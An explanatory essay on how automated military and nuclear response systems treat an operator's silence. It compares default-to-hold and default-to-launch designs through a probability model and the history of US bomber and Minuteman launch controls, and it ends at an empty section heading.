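# Default-to-launch and default-to-hold designs for human override of automated military responses

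## Command, veto and silence: the basic designs

Armed forces use computers to detect attacks, track incoming weapons and prepare a response. Most of these systems let a human override the prepared response in one of two ways. Either the response happens only if the human orders it, or it happens unless the human stops it. The two designs produce much the same result when an alert officer has a working console and time to think. If the officer gives no answer, the first design withholds the response and the second carries it out. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the system will do without an answer, and that decision is its default.

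The choice of default matters most in nuclear retaliation. An attacker may try to kill the people who can order it or cut their communications, so planners have to allow for getting no answer. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Air defence missile crews face the same choice with less at stake and far less time.

Two automated retaliation systems may have the same sensors, software and officer, and differ only in what they do when the officer doesn't answer. In a simple example, radars report missiles heading for a country's own missile fields. A computer prepares a retaliatory salvo and gives the officer ten minutes to turn one key for yes or another for no. Both systems fire if the officer turns the yes key and hold if the officer turns the no key. If the ten minutes run out and the officer has turned neither, the first system holds because it can fire only after a yes,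 while the second fires because only a no can stop it.

A default-to-hold machine acts only on a positive command, which is an affirmative, authenticated human order to act. A default-to-launch machine acts unless an officer vetoes the response. A veto is useful only during the veto window, which opens when the officer can first judge the proposed response and closes when nobody can stop it any longer. In both designs, silence is the absence of a valid human input within the time allowed. The officer may be dead, cut off by a failed link, hesitating, confused, or content with the default. An officer who agrees with the default, whether it is to launch or to hold, has no need to respond, so neither machine can tell whether a silent officer agrees or is dead.

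### What silence can do

Railways have long dealt with a milder form of the problem. A train keeps running if its driver collapses at the controls, so designers gave the cab a dead-man's device, a pedal or handle that the driver must keep in position. Many locomotives also have an alerter, which US federal regulations, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, define as a device that monitors how the driver works the controls. If nothing changes within a set time, the alerter gives a sequence of sounds and lights. If the driver still neither moves a control nor presses the reset, it applies a "penalty brake" that stops the train. A related rule, also on CustomsMobile, lets the railway set the timing, but the railway must consider the train's top speed and the capabilities of the signals, and must document its reasons.

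On the railway, a driver's silence stops the train. A different device could respond to the same silence by calling a second driver to the cab, who would decide whether to go on or stop. A third, which no railway would install, could open the throttle. In a military system, silence can likewise have three effects: it can stop the response, transfer the decision to someone else, or release the response. A system that stops the response on silence is default-to-hold, and one that releases it is default-to-launch. A system that transfers the decision fires nothing by itself. Most real "dead hand" systems are of this kind, including, on the usual account, the Soviet Union's Perimeter. The popular name is misleading because the railway device it comes from stops the train.

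As in the railway case, all three designs detect only whether a signal is present, which is an unreliable sign of whether a person is dead or incapacitated. At Waterfall, New South Wales, in 2003, a driver had a cardiac arrest and the weight of his legs held the pedal in place, so the emergency brake never came on. The opposite error occurs when a healthy driver fails to answer the alarm in time and the train brakes unnecessarily. Railways can tolerate this second error because it delays a train by only a few minutes. In a default-to-launch system, the second error is far more dangerous, because a broken cable may block the veto of an officer who is alive and has turned the no key, and the system would then launch.

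### Whose silence, and at which stage

Real weapon systems involve several officers and several decisions, unlike the single-officer, single-decision case considered so far. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, lists the parts of a nuclear force in roughly chronological order: the development and upkeep of the weapons, early-warning satellites and radars, crisis intelligence and assessment, the command and communications network, the operational units with their missiles, and missile defence. This discussion of defaults needs only four stages at which a human may have a decision to make, each of which can have its own default.

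| Stage | What the human decides | If silence holds | If silence releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Whether to switch the system on, or into an automatic mode | The system stays off | The system arms itself, for instance at a given alert level |
| Warning | Whether the sensors' report is genuine | The alarm goes no further | The alarm goes forward as genuine |
| Authorisation | Whether to respond | No order goes out | The order goes out when the time expires |
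| Execution | Whether to carry out the order | The weapons stay where they are | The weapons fire unless the crew stops them |

If any stage in the chain defaults to hold, silence from the human at that stage stops the whole launch. For example, a system might send out a launch order when the head of government fails to answer, but its missiles cannot leave until two officers in a bunker turn their keys. This system defaults to launch at the first stage and to hold at the second, so if an attack kills all three people, no missiles launch. Anyone who uses the label "default-to-launch" should therefore specify whose silence it refers to and at which stage.

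If the two launch officers have trained for years to turn their keys on any authentic order, they will check the code and leave others to judge whether the order is wise. Their stage still guards against a launch by a machine alone, but it may add very little as a second opinion on whether the attack is real.

The same unevenness exists within single weapons. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish four weapon functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) and point out that a machine may perform only some of them alone. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger themselves but do not choose their targets. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but a human controls the trigger. The label "autonomous" is therefore little help in predicting what happens if either weapon's operator does not respond.

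A default can also change during an engagement. A 2012 US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons allows some of them to select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the directive requires such a weapon to end the engagement or seek further input before continuing if it cannot complete the engagement as its operator intended. The operator's silence therefore lets the weapon proceed only while the engagement goes as intended, after which the weapon should stop unless it receives further input. This rule depends on the weapon's ability to detect that it has departed from the operator's intention, which is hardest when its sensors are wrong.

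Activation is the easiest stage to overlook, because it may come hours or days before any alarm. The American Patriot air defence missile has a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator must order each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself while the operator monitors it. *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), a study by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the switch between modes as "trading" control, in which the human hands the task over, in contrast to "shared" control, in which human and computer each handle part of it at the same time. An operator who switches to automatic mode has given a positive command, but a general one, before knowing which objects will appear on the radar. The claim that a human authorised the engagement may therefore be true only of the activation stage.

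### Consent, exception and the loop

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the two basic designs management by consent and management by exception, terms they developed largely through work on airliner cockpits. Under management by consent, the automation works toward its assigned goals but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or before certain critical steps. The Airbus A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects. For example, a flight management computer may follow a stored route until someone enters a change.

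The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences* strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as their reason. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, when workload was high, and when the task was not critical. Responding to a missile attack is both extremely urgent, which would favour exception, and extremely critical, which would favour consent. A survey about flying airliners cannot settle which should take priority.

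A finer scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their scale has ten levels of automation. In the later version that Hawley and colleagues apply to air defence, the human does everything at level 1, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the human. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. The two basic designs are the next two levels:

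- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves.
- Level 6: the computer allows the operator a restricted time to veto before it acts automatically.

From level 7 upwards the operator learns of the action only afterwards, if at all.

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the scale, but if the operator says nothing, a level 5 system holds and a level 6 system acts. Level 6 also covers very different systems, depending on how long the "restricted time" for a veto lasts. An hour gives the operator time to make telephone calls and reconsider. If the window is shorter than the time it takes to read the screen, the operator is in practice at level 7, and learns of the action only after it has happened. The scale has no level for transfer on silence, in which a second person has to decide, because it describes one operator and one computer.

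Military and diplomatic writing more often uses the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses the US Defense Department's definition, under which a human is in the loop when the weapon requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise their engagement. A human on the loop can stop an automated action, but the system does not need that human's input to choose or attack a target. At the engagement stage, therefore, "in the loop" corresponds to management by consent and "on the loop" to management by exception. Neither phrase covers the other stages unless the speaker adds them. A government could truthfully report a human in the loop at execution even if a computer supplied the warning and nobody checked it.

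A further objection to relying much on the word "in" comes from an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, whom Firlej and Taeihagh quote. It observed that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation had an interest in playing down manual approval, because it was arguing that judgement can also enter through a weapon's design, but its observation is sound. A default-to-hold design ensures that somebody acts before the weapon does, but it cannot make that person think first. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, gives some reason to doubt that they will.

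### Always, never and "positive control"

The choice of default raises an older problem of nuclear command, the always/never dilemma. The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux describes it in an essay for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies: nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered, but never without proper authorisation. Measures that serve one of these demands tend to harm the other. As Lindsay explains, weapons that can be launched at a moment's notice, or set off by an automatic trigger, are more likely to go off inadvertently. Weapons that are disconnected from the command network and covered with safeguards are more likely to be destroyed or disabled in a crisis before anyone can use them. Both failures weaken deterrence, because an enemy has less to fear from weapons that may not work, and less reason for restraint if the weapons may strike anyway.

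According to Lindsay, both sides in the film *Dr. Strangelove* take "always" too far. The Soviet side builds a doomsday device that an attack will trigger automatically, and the American side gives too much authority to an unbalanced wing commander. Together they cause the launch that "never" was supposed to prevent. The American case shows that having a human at every stage does not guarantee against such a launch either, if the wrong person can give the positive command.

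Default-to-hold leans towards "never". Silence launches nothing, whatever its cause, so an enemy who can cause silence may escape retaliation. Default-to-launch leans towards "always", though strictly it goes further, because "always" concerns weapons that somebody has ordered to launch, and silence is not an order. Its defender has to reply that the leader gave the order earlier, by activating the system and so authorising retaliation in case of silence. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such standing consent counts as "proper authorisation" of a particular launch, based on evidence the leader never saw. The rest is about which outcome is safe, and this is where fail-safe and fail-deadly designs differ.

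"Positive control" has two meanings in nuclear command, and they can conflict. Writers often use it for the "always" side of the dilemma, meaning the assured ability to launch when the proper authority gives the order, and pair it with "negative control", the ability to prevent any other use. But the phrase also names the rule that nothing proceeds without an affirmative order. The US Strategic Air Command used it this way for its bombers, which on an alert would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a coded order to go on. A general who asks for more positive control in the first sense may want spare transmitters, deputies with the power to launch, or even an automatic release if headquarters falls silent, but positive control in the second sense forbids automatic release.

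American law comes close to the second sense. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, quoted by the Arms Control Association, Congress declared that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. "Positive" there means that a person must act. The term "positive command" has the same meaning and does not cover whether the weapons would work once the command arrived.

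## When the default matters: a model of alarms, answers and silence

The two defaults differ only when nobody answers. The choice between them therefore depends on how often officers fail to answer, and on whether they fail more often in real attacks than in false alarms. A small model can combine these factors, but it helps to start with one in which officers always answer.

### An operator who always answers

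*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a weapon that finds objects and classifies each one as a target or as "noise", meaning something that only resembles a target. An operator, who has some separate information about the object, then decides whether to engage it. The operator is in the loop in one version of the weapon and on the loop in the other. In both versions, the operator can also order an attack on an object the weapon has classified as noise.

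A rational operator weighs the machine's classification against the separate information and picks the action with the higher expected value. An operator in the loop must press a button to engage a target, while an operator on the loop must press one to abort. Both make the same choice, so the weapon fires in exactly the same cases. This equivalence holds because doing nothing is always a deliberate decision in the model, which doesn't include time or the possibility that an operator is incapacitated, hesitates too long or loses communications.

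Douer and Meyer built the model to measure how much of the outcome the operator determines. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which is zero when a result is certain and highest when all results are equally likely. If X is the operator's choice and Y is the machine's classification, the human share, which they call causal responsibility, is

H(X|Y) / H(X)

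Here H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about the operator's choice, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer learns how the machine classified the object. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the operator's choices are independent of the machine's classifications, the share is 1.

The human share depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from noise. This ability, called detection sensitivity, is the distance in standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average reading for noise. In the main example, one object in five is a target, and the operator and the machine's designers agree on the value of each possible outcome. The human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and it is close to zero when the machine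 is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to revise a judgement.

The operator in these calculations follows the machine because it is usually right, not out of laziness or gullibility. The human share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad different errors would be. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the share rises from under 10% to 40–50% when the operator's threshold for engaging is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. An officer who dreads a mistaken launch far more than the designers did would therefore have more influence than one who shares their priorities.

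Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments where people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted shares of responsibility correlated strongly with the participants' actual shares. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it less than they should have, so their share was larger than the model predicted.

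A low share is weaker evidence against the value of a veto than it may seem, because the measure averages over all cases. Suppose a machine classifies 500 of 1,000 objects as targets, and the operator follows every classification except one, vetoing a single attack. The formula gives the operator a share of about 1%, even if that veto prevented a nuclear war. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later added measures for a single past event, which suit such a case better.

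The model's results are more worrying when officers have no information of their own. An officer who knows of the attack only from the machine's screen has nothing to weigh against the machine's report. If that officer always answers, and does so rationally, the decision under either default depends only on the report and the officer's view of the consequences.

### Adding silence

Suppose now that the officer sometimes fails to answer. The console has the same yes and no keys as before. Suppose also that an officer who does answer judges equally well under both defaults. Every answered alarm then ends the same way in both designs and drops out of the comparison. The designs differ only when the officer is silent:

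| The operator is silent and the alarm is | Default-to-hold | Default-to-launch |
|---|---|---|
| Real | No response within the window (loss: Lmiss) | Retaliation goes ahead |
| False | Nothing happens | Mistaken launch (loss: Lfalse) |

Each loss is the extra harm compared with the better outcome in the same row. The attack itself does damage under either default, so Lmiss excludes that damage.

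The better default depends on how likely the alarm is to be real once the officer has failed to answer. Three quantities determine this:

- q is the chance that an alarm is real, before anyone knows whether the officer will answer.
- rA is the chance that the officer answers in time during a real attack.
- rF is the chance that the officer answers in time during a false alarm.

Out of all alarms, a fraction q × (1 − rA) are real and unanswered, and a fraction (1 − q) × (1 − rF) are false and unanswered. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of an attack, given an alarm and silence:

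odds = q/(1 − q) × (1 − rA)/(1 − rF)

The term q/(1 − q) is the odds of an attack before accounting for the officers' silence. The other term adjusts those odds by comparing how often officers are silent in real attacks and in false alarms. Dividing the updated odds by one plus the updated odds gives the probability of an attack, p.

A system that launches on silence is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × Lfalse. A system that holds is wrong with probability p, and its expected loss is p × Lmiss. Launching therefore has the lower expected loss only if

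p > Lfalse / (Lfalse + Lmiss)

This threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal, and 25% if a missed response is three times as bad as a mistaken launch. The method is common in engineering. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses the same inputs (error rates, losses and the prior probability of a failure) to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

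### A worked example

In a hypothetical system, one alarm in 100 is real. The officer is able to answer during only half of real attacks, but answers 99% of false alarms. Out of 10,000 alarms, 100 are real, and 50 of those go unanswered. The other 9,900 are false, and 99 of those go unanswered. Of the 149 unanswered alarms, 50 are real, so silence raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 34%.

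If a shorter window lets the officer answer only 70% of false alarms and everything else stays the same, the unanswered false alarms rise from 99 to 2,970, and the probability of an attack given silence is only about 1.7%.

| | Officer answers 99% of false alarms | Officer answers 70% of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered real attacks per 10,000 alarms | 50 | 50 |
| Unanswered false alarms per 10,000 alarms | 99 | 2,970 |
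| Probability of attack given silence | about 34% | about 1.7% |
| Better default if the losses are equal (threshold 50%) | Hold | Hold |
| Better default if a missed response is three times as bad (threshold 25%) | Launch | Launch would need 25%, so hold |

Launching has the lower expected loss in only one of the four comparisons, and only because a missed response counts three times as much as a mistaken launch. Even there, it produces 99 mistaken launches for every 50 justified ones. The officer in that column misses 10 false alarms in 1,000, and launching loses its advantage if that figure rises above about 15. With the shorter window, launching would have the lower expected loss only if a missed response were more than about 59 times as bad as a mistaken launch.

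The result depends just as much on the quality of the warning system. If only one alarm in 1,000 is real, silence from the more reliable officer raises the probability of attack to about 4.8%, well below both thresholds.

A designer might try to improve the warning system by having it wait for more data before it raises the alarm, but waiting uses up the officer's time. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, found the same conflict in cars. They modelled a computer that detects when the car in front has braked sharply and its own driver has not reacted. It can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Braking prevents more accidents, because drivers sometimes ignore warnings. If the computer misreads the road, a needless warning and needless braking are equally likely, but the braking does more harm because the car behind may run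 into the back. Waiting longer would reduce these mistakes but leave a driver who is warned less time to respond.

In the missile example, suppose that waiting for another sensor doubles q to 2% but cuts the share of false alarms that the officer answers from 99% to 90%. Although the alarm is now twice as likely to be real, the probability of attack given silence falls from 34% to about 9%, because silence is ten times as common in false alarms as before.

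The size of Lmiss depends partly on whether the country can still retaliate later. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that having the option to launch before incoming missiles land makes a decision to launch more likely only when the alarm is false, because the United States would respond to a genuine attack anyway. On that view, a system that holds on silence only delays retaliation, and Lmiss is small. The argument is weaker if the attack might kill everyone who could give the order later, which is what worries the builders of dead-hand systems. The size of both losses is disputed, and the formula does not determine it.

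### Silence as evidence of attack

A dead-man design treats silence as evidence of an attack. The car computer gets its evidence of danger from the sensor that tracks the car in front, although the driver's failure to brake gives it a reason to intervene. In the missile model, silence is good evidence only if officers are silent far more often in real attacks than in false alarms. If one alarm in 100 is real, and a missed response is as bad as a mistaken launch, silence must be more than 99 times as common in real attacks to justify launching. If a missed response is three times as bad, silence must be more than 33 times as common. In the worked example, it is 50 times as common with the longer window but only 1.7 times as common with the shorter one.

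If officers are equally likely to answer real and false alarms, their silence is not evidence either way. Silence can even be a sign that the alarm is false, because officers tend to hesitate over weak or contradictory evidence, and false alarms may well produce more of that than real attacks do. For example, if officers answer 90% of real alarms and only 70% of false ones, silence lowers the probability of attack from 1% to about 0.3%.

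Timing matters for the same reason. While the missiles are still in flight, an officer can usually answer as easily in a real attack as in a false alarm, so silence is poor evidence of an attack unless an earlier strike or sabotage could already have reached the command post. Silence becomes better evidence after the first weapons have landed, provided that little else could have silenced the same people at the same time.

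On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command lost every link to NORAD, the North American air defence command, and all contact with the three radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles. The incident appears in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* by Phillips, a physician who campaigned against nuclear weapons and took much of the list's detail from the political scientist Scott Sagan. The links supposedly ran over independent routes, so the officers had to choose between enemy action and what looked like an extraordinary coincidence. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence*, a Soviet first strike "had to be assumed". Bomber crews started their engines but were told not to take off without further orders. A bomber already in the air near the radar station at Thule, Greenland, reached the stations by radio and reported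 that there had been no attack. All the supposedly separate lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

If two independent lines each fail on one day in 1,000, they fail together on about one day in a million. If both depend on one relay station that fails on one day in 1,000, they fail together a thousand times as often. A designer who wrongly assumed the lines were independent would misestimate rF, badly underestimating how often innocent silence occurs and treating silence as stronger evidence than it is.

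One remedy is equipment that can distinguish a destroyed link from a broken one. The United States installed bomb alarms near cities and military sites for this purpose. Each alarm would show red at command posts if its sensor detected a nuclear flash, and yellow if it lost contact for any other reason. But such equipment can fail in the same outage that breaks the link. During the power failure in the northeastern states in November 1965, all the alarms in the area should have shown yellow. According to Phillips, circuit errors turned two of them red, in different cities, and the command centre of the civilian Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert.

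Adding a second kind of evidence helps less if a single event can produce both kinds. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's RAND paper on inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, examines this problem in the Perimeter system. As generally described, the system treats an apparent nuclear detonation combined with the loss of its links to the national leadership as evidence of an attack, and a human operator in a bunker then makes the final decision. Barrett draws a fault tree, a diagram that traces an outcome back to its possible causes. The apparent detonation could come from a terrorist bomb or a meteorite, and the links could fail through a cyberattack or a technical fault. In one of his scenarios, a single terrorist bomb near Moscow both sets off the sensors and cuts the links.

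A large meteorite explosion near Moscow at the wrong moment is unlikely, though Barrett gives a worldwide average of about eight explosions a year with the energy of at least one kiloton of explosive. A more likely problem is that leaders usually leave the system off until a crisis, and a crisis also makes innocent silence more common. In Barrett's scenario, the crisis overloads the communication channels and brings a growing number of apparent cyberattacks. A crisis may well raise the chance that an alarm is real, but it also raises the chance that the links will fail for some other reason. The operator in the bunker has little information beyond the system's own indications, which is the weak position that Douer and Meyer describe.

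### The assumptions behind the model

The formula requires known probabilities. An air force can estimate rF from drills and past false alarms, but it has no comparable record for q or rA, because no country has ever gone through a nuclear missile attack with such a system in place. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, on the American command and warning system, notes that a small base of evidence may leave such figures "fuzzy". Even so, the true probability could be several times the estimated 1.7% and still be below a 25% threshold. The case for launching in the worked example is much more sensitive to error, because it depends on whether officers miss 10 or 16 false alarms in 1,000.

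Another assumption is that officers judge equally well under both defaults. An officer whose yes is necessary for a launch may examine the evidence more carefully than one who need only object, or may approve out of habit. Experiments on human override test which happens. The two-key console matters here too, because if there is only a no key, an officer who believes the attack is real will stay silent on purpose. Suppose such officers never veto a real response and veto 99% of false alarms. Of 10,000 alarms, they stay silent on all 100 real ones and 99 of the 9,900 false ones, so about half of the launches are mistaken even though the officers judge more than 99% of alarms correctly.

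The model also has no adversary. Silence in the model is an accident of war or machinery and occurs at a stable rate, but an enemy who can cut a link can choose when silence occurs.

Finally, the calculation leaves out deterrence because q stays the same under either default. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear launch and coercion, points out that using nuclear weapons against a country that can strike back may be irrational. An enemy may therefore doubt that a leader would carry out the threat. If automatic retaliation made the threat more believable and real attacks rarer, default-to-launch could reduce total harm even where the table favours holding. It could also increase total harm if a frightened rival struck first, or if the rival responded by automating its own forces, which would add the risk of its false alarms.

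## Systems in which nothing is launched without a human command

American nuclear forces are the best documented example of a default-to-hold system. Their equipment and procedures have changed a good deal since the 1950s, but bombers and land-based missiles have needed a positive command before attacking.

### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s the United States relied mainly on bombers to deliver nuclear weapons. A surprise attack could destroy them on their runways, so the Strategic Air Command (SAC) wanted to get them into the air at the first warning, even if the warning might be false. Under a procedure it adopted in 1958, the bombers would take off and fly towards their targets to a set point outside Soviet territory, where each crew would turn back unless it had received a valid coded order to continue.

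SAC called the procedure "fail safe", an engineering term for equipment that goes into a safe state when it fails. The failure SAC had in mind was a lost message, in which case the bomber returned home. SAC later preferred the name "positive control".

A commander could therefore send the bombers up on doubtful evidence and delay the decision to attack for hours. The flights still carried a risk, because a Soviet radar operator could not know that an approaching bomber would turn round. In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council about American bombers flying towards its borders.

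Having bombers turn back if they received no order also gave no protection against a false one. In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a technical fault sends the attack order to a group of bombers, and the crews obey it. The US Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a safety study of the new Minuteman missile, mentions in passing that James Fletcher's committee discovered "a dangerous defect" in the real system for alerting SAC's aircraft. The committee reported the defect to headquarters, but the study does not describe it.

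### From the president to the silo

Nobody can recall a Minuteman missile after launch, so every check has to come before it leaves its silo. The Air Force had 400 of these missiles in silos in 2020. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centres, each with a two-officer crew responsible for ten missiles. Buried cables connect the whole squadron, so a command from one centre can reach all 50 missiles.

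Only the president can authorise a launch, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, which describes the procedure at a former launch centre. The crews receive the order as a coded message. They check that it is complete and in the right format, then compare parts of it with secret codes stored in the centre. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2019), which draws mainly on information from Mitch Cannon, a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, adds that the codes for a launch order are used only once and kept in containers that prevent anyone from reading them beforehand. It also repeats an old crew maxim that if the cook brings a launch order down with lunch and the codes match, you act on it. The Air Force expects the crew's response to be automatic.

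The officers take their launch keys from a safe with two combination locks, one for each officer. They then enter an unlock code that enables the missiles to respond to a launch command. An officer quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the Air Force's 90th Missile Wing, compares this step to cocking a pistol. To launch the missiles, both officers turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.

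Even then, the crew has sent only one launch vote, and an immediate launch needs a second from another crew or an airborne command post. When the second vote arrives, gas generators push the 80-ton doors off the silos and the missiles launch. The National Park Service says the crew's whole task takes less than five minutes.

A launch crew sends no vote if the president gives no order, the message fails its checks, or one of the crew's officers will not turn a key. But the squadron needs only two votes, so it can still launch if three of its five crews are dead, cut off or unwilling.

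### Locks, and the dispute over eight zeroes

The Fletcher committee wanted a lock on the missiles that was separate from the launch command. It considered stationing people in a hardened room beside every silo, with a switch that cut the power to the igniter. The Air Force estimated that staffing 600 silos round the clock would double the missile's operating cost over five years. The committee settled for remote switches in the launch centres. Each centre would send a continuous tone to its ten silos, and the missiles would stay safe as long as the tone lasted. Cannon (2018) confirms in *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* that the first Minutemen worked this way, and that the crew began a launch by switching off the tone.

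A cut cable also stopped the tone, and so enabled the missile. The engineers called this link "fail-enabled" and chose it deliberately, because with a fail-safe link, a single explosion that cut the cables around one launch centre would have disabled ten missiles. Losing the tone enabled a missile but did not launch it, because a launch still needed votes. Silence on the bomber's radio and silence on the missile's cable therefore had opposite effects, although both systems defaulted to hold.

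Later Minutemen had a lock with a code, but people still disagree about whether the code was any obstacle. The best-known critic was Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later studied nuclear command at Princeton. According to his National Park Service biography, he was in charge of ten missiles and had back-up responsibility for 40 more. A 2013 blog post, *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter*, reproduces a column in which Blair recalls telling the former defence secretary Robert McNamara that SAC had set the locks to all zeroes and that everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." Blair thought SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks getting in the way.

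Blair (2015) uses the technical manuals to dispute the Air Force's statement to Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeroes to enable or launch a Minuteman. In the 1973 manual, the launch centre's enable panel has eight thumbwheels, normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist has the crew turn a switch to "enable" and includes no step for entering a code. Such a step first appears in the manual of March 1978. By then, Strategic Air Command (SAC) had replaced the panels, and crews had to dial in a code that arrived with the launch order. According to SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, SAC made the change so that one officer could sleep while the other kept watch. To make that safe, it had to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre.

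These documents support Blair's claim that, before the change, the launch centres already held everything needed to enable the missiles. They are less conclusive about whether the zeroes were the code. In the 1973 manual, turning the switch makes a "secure code" available to the control panel. The equipment may have stored some other code, and the zeroes may have been only the usual position of the dials. In that case the Air Force's denial could be literally true, but the crews would still have needed no secret number from outside. Two crews acting together could have launched without the president, and only training, screening and mutual supervision prevented them. After the change, they also lacked the code needed to enable the missiles.

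According to Wiese, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that maintenance teams at Minot, in North Dakota, visit the silos every year to change the codes, a process that can take up to 20 hours.

Codes also have to protect against electrical noise, because a default-to-hold system can fail if a fault imitates a command. The early Minuteman's last check was a mechanical decoder, which advanced one step for each correct bit of an 18-bit code and returned to the start at the first wrong one. There are 262,144 possible codes. If a fault fed random signals into the decoder and each attempt took a tenth of a second, the right code would come up after about seven hours on average. The US Air Force committee judged that 15 hours would probably be enough to trigger a launch. It recommended that the decoder wait at least a minute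 after each wrong code, which would raise the average to about six months. Other checks came before the decoder, so these figures measure only the decoder's weakness, not the likelihood of an accident.

Crews in 1962 had instructions for a missile that seemed to be partway to launching by itself. Blair quotes a manual on an alarm that meant about half the conditions for launch had been met and one more malfunction could start a countdown. The crew was told to start calibrating the missile's guidance system, which would block a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, SAC could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it would fall in and crush the missile.

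### Refusal, and the vote that ran out into launch

Minuteman crews can send a command to inhibit a launch as well as a command to launch. On the consoles Cannon describes, from around 1968, the launch switch needed a key. The inhibit switch was under a plastic cover, which crews normally left open so they could reach the switch at once. Crews also tested the inhibit command on every missile each day, using the real code.

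A single crew cannot use it to permanently stop an authorised launch. Wiese explains that several launch centres can override one that tries to inhibit a launch. The article classes this override as "positive control", which here means the assured ability to launch. Crew screening serves the same two purposes, as it is meant to remove people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when they receive one.

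The reasoning behind the override dates from the first Minuteman design. If an inhibit command always prevailed, an enemy agent in one launch centre, or an officer who had lost his nerve, could have paralysed 50 missiles. The designers therefore let a second launch vote start the countdown despite an inhibit command. They also added a timer in case an attack left only one crew alive and nobody could send the second vote. According to the committee's report, a single surviving launch centre could launch the whole squadron after a delay of six hours.

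| What the crews do (1961 design) | What the missiles do |
|---|---|
| No crew votes to launch | Stay in their silos |
| One crew votes and the others are silent | Launch after six hours |
| One crew votes and another inhibits | Hold, but one further vote from a different centre starts the countdown |
| Two crews vote | Start the countdown, even if another crew inhibits |

The second row describes a veto window inside a default-to-hold system. Once one crew has given a positive command, the other four are in a default-to-launch system. They would learn of the command when their consoles showed a launch in process, and would have up to six hours to object.

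Six hours of silence is fairly good evidence that the other crews are dead. For the missiles to launch by mistake, all four crews would have to miss or ignore the signal for six hours, or lose their links for that long. The most likely cause would be a shared fault. In October 2010 a squadron in Wyoming lost communication with all 50 of its missiles for nearly 45 minutes, about an eighth of the six hours (Cronk 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). The crews restored contact by switching control of all the missiles to one launch centre, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An Air Force spokesman said there had never been any danger of an unauthorised launch.

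The committee was more worried about what happened after a successful veto. The squadron remained primed until someone visited every silo to reset it, and some crews might not know this. They would already be on edge and waiting for an order ("quite trigger happy", in the report's words), and one disturbed officer's centre could now cast the one vote still needed to launch. The committee recommended that the missiles return automatically to normal alert after a lone vote.

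John Bower, of the RAND Corporation, had proposed a more complete change. A lone vote would lapse after about five minutes, so silence from the other crews would cancel the launch. A crew that believed it was the only survivor could send a coded roll call to the other centres. If none replied, the system would accept that crew's vote alone. Bower's design still treated silence as a sign that the other crews were dead, but only after they had failed to answer the roll call.

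The six-hour timer was part of the 1961 design, and today's missiles may not have it. Minuteman still had some form of single-vote launch as a back-up in 2001, but Wiese quotes the missile wing's senior code controller as saying, "One crew can't launch by themselves." Both could be true if the back-up becomes available only after the other crews are gone.

### The six-hour prompt

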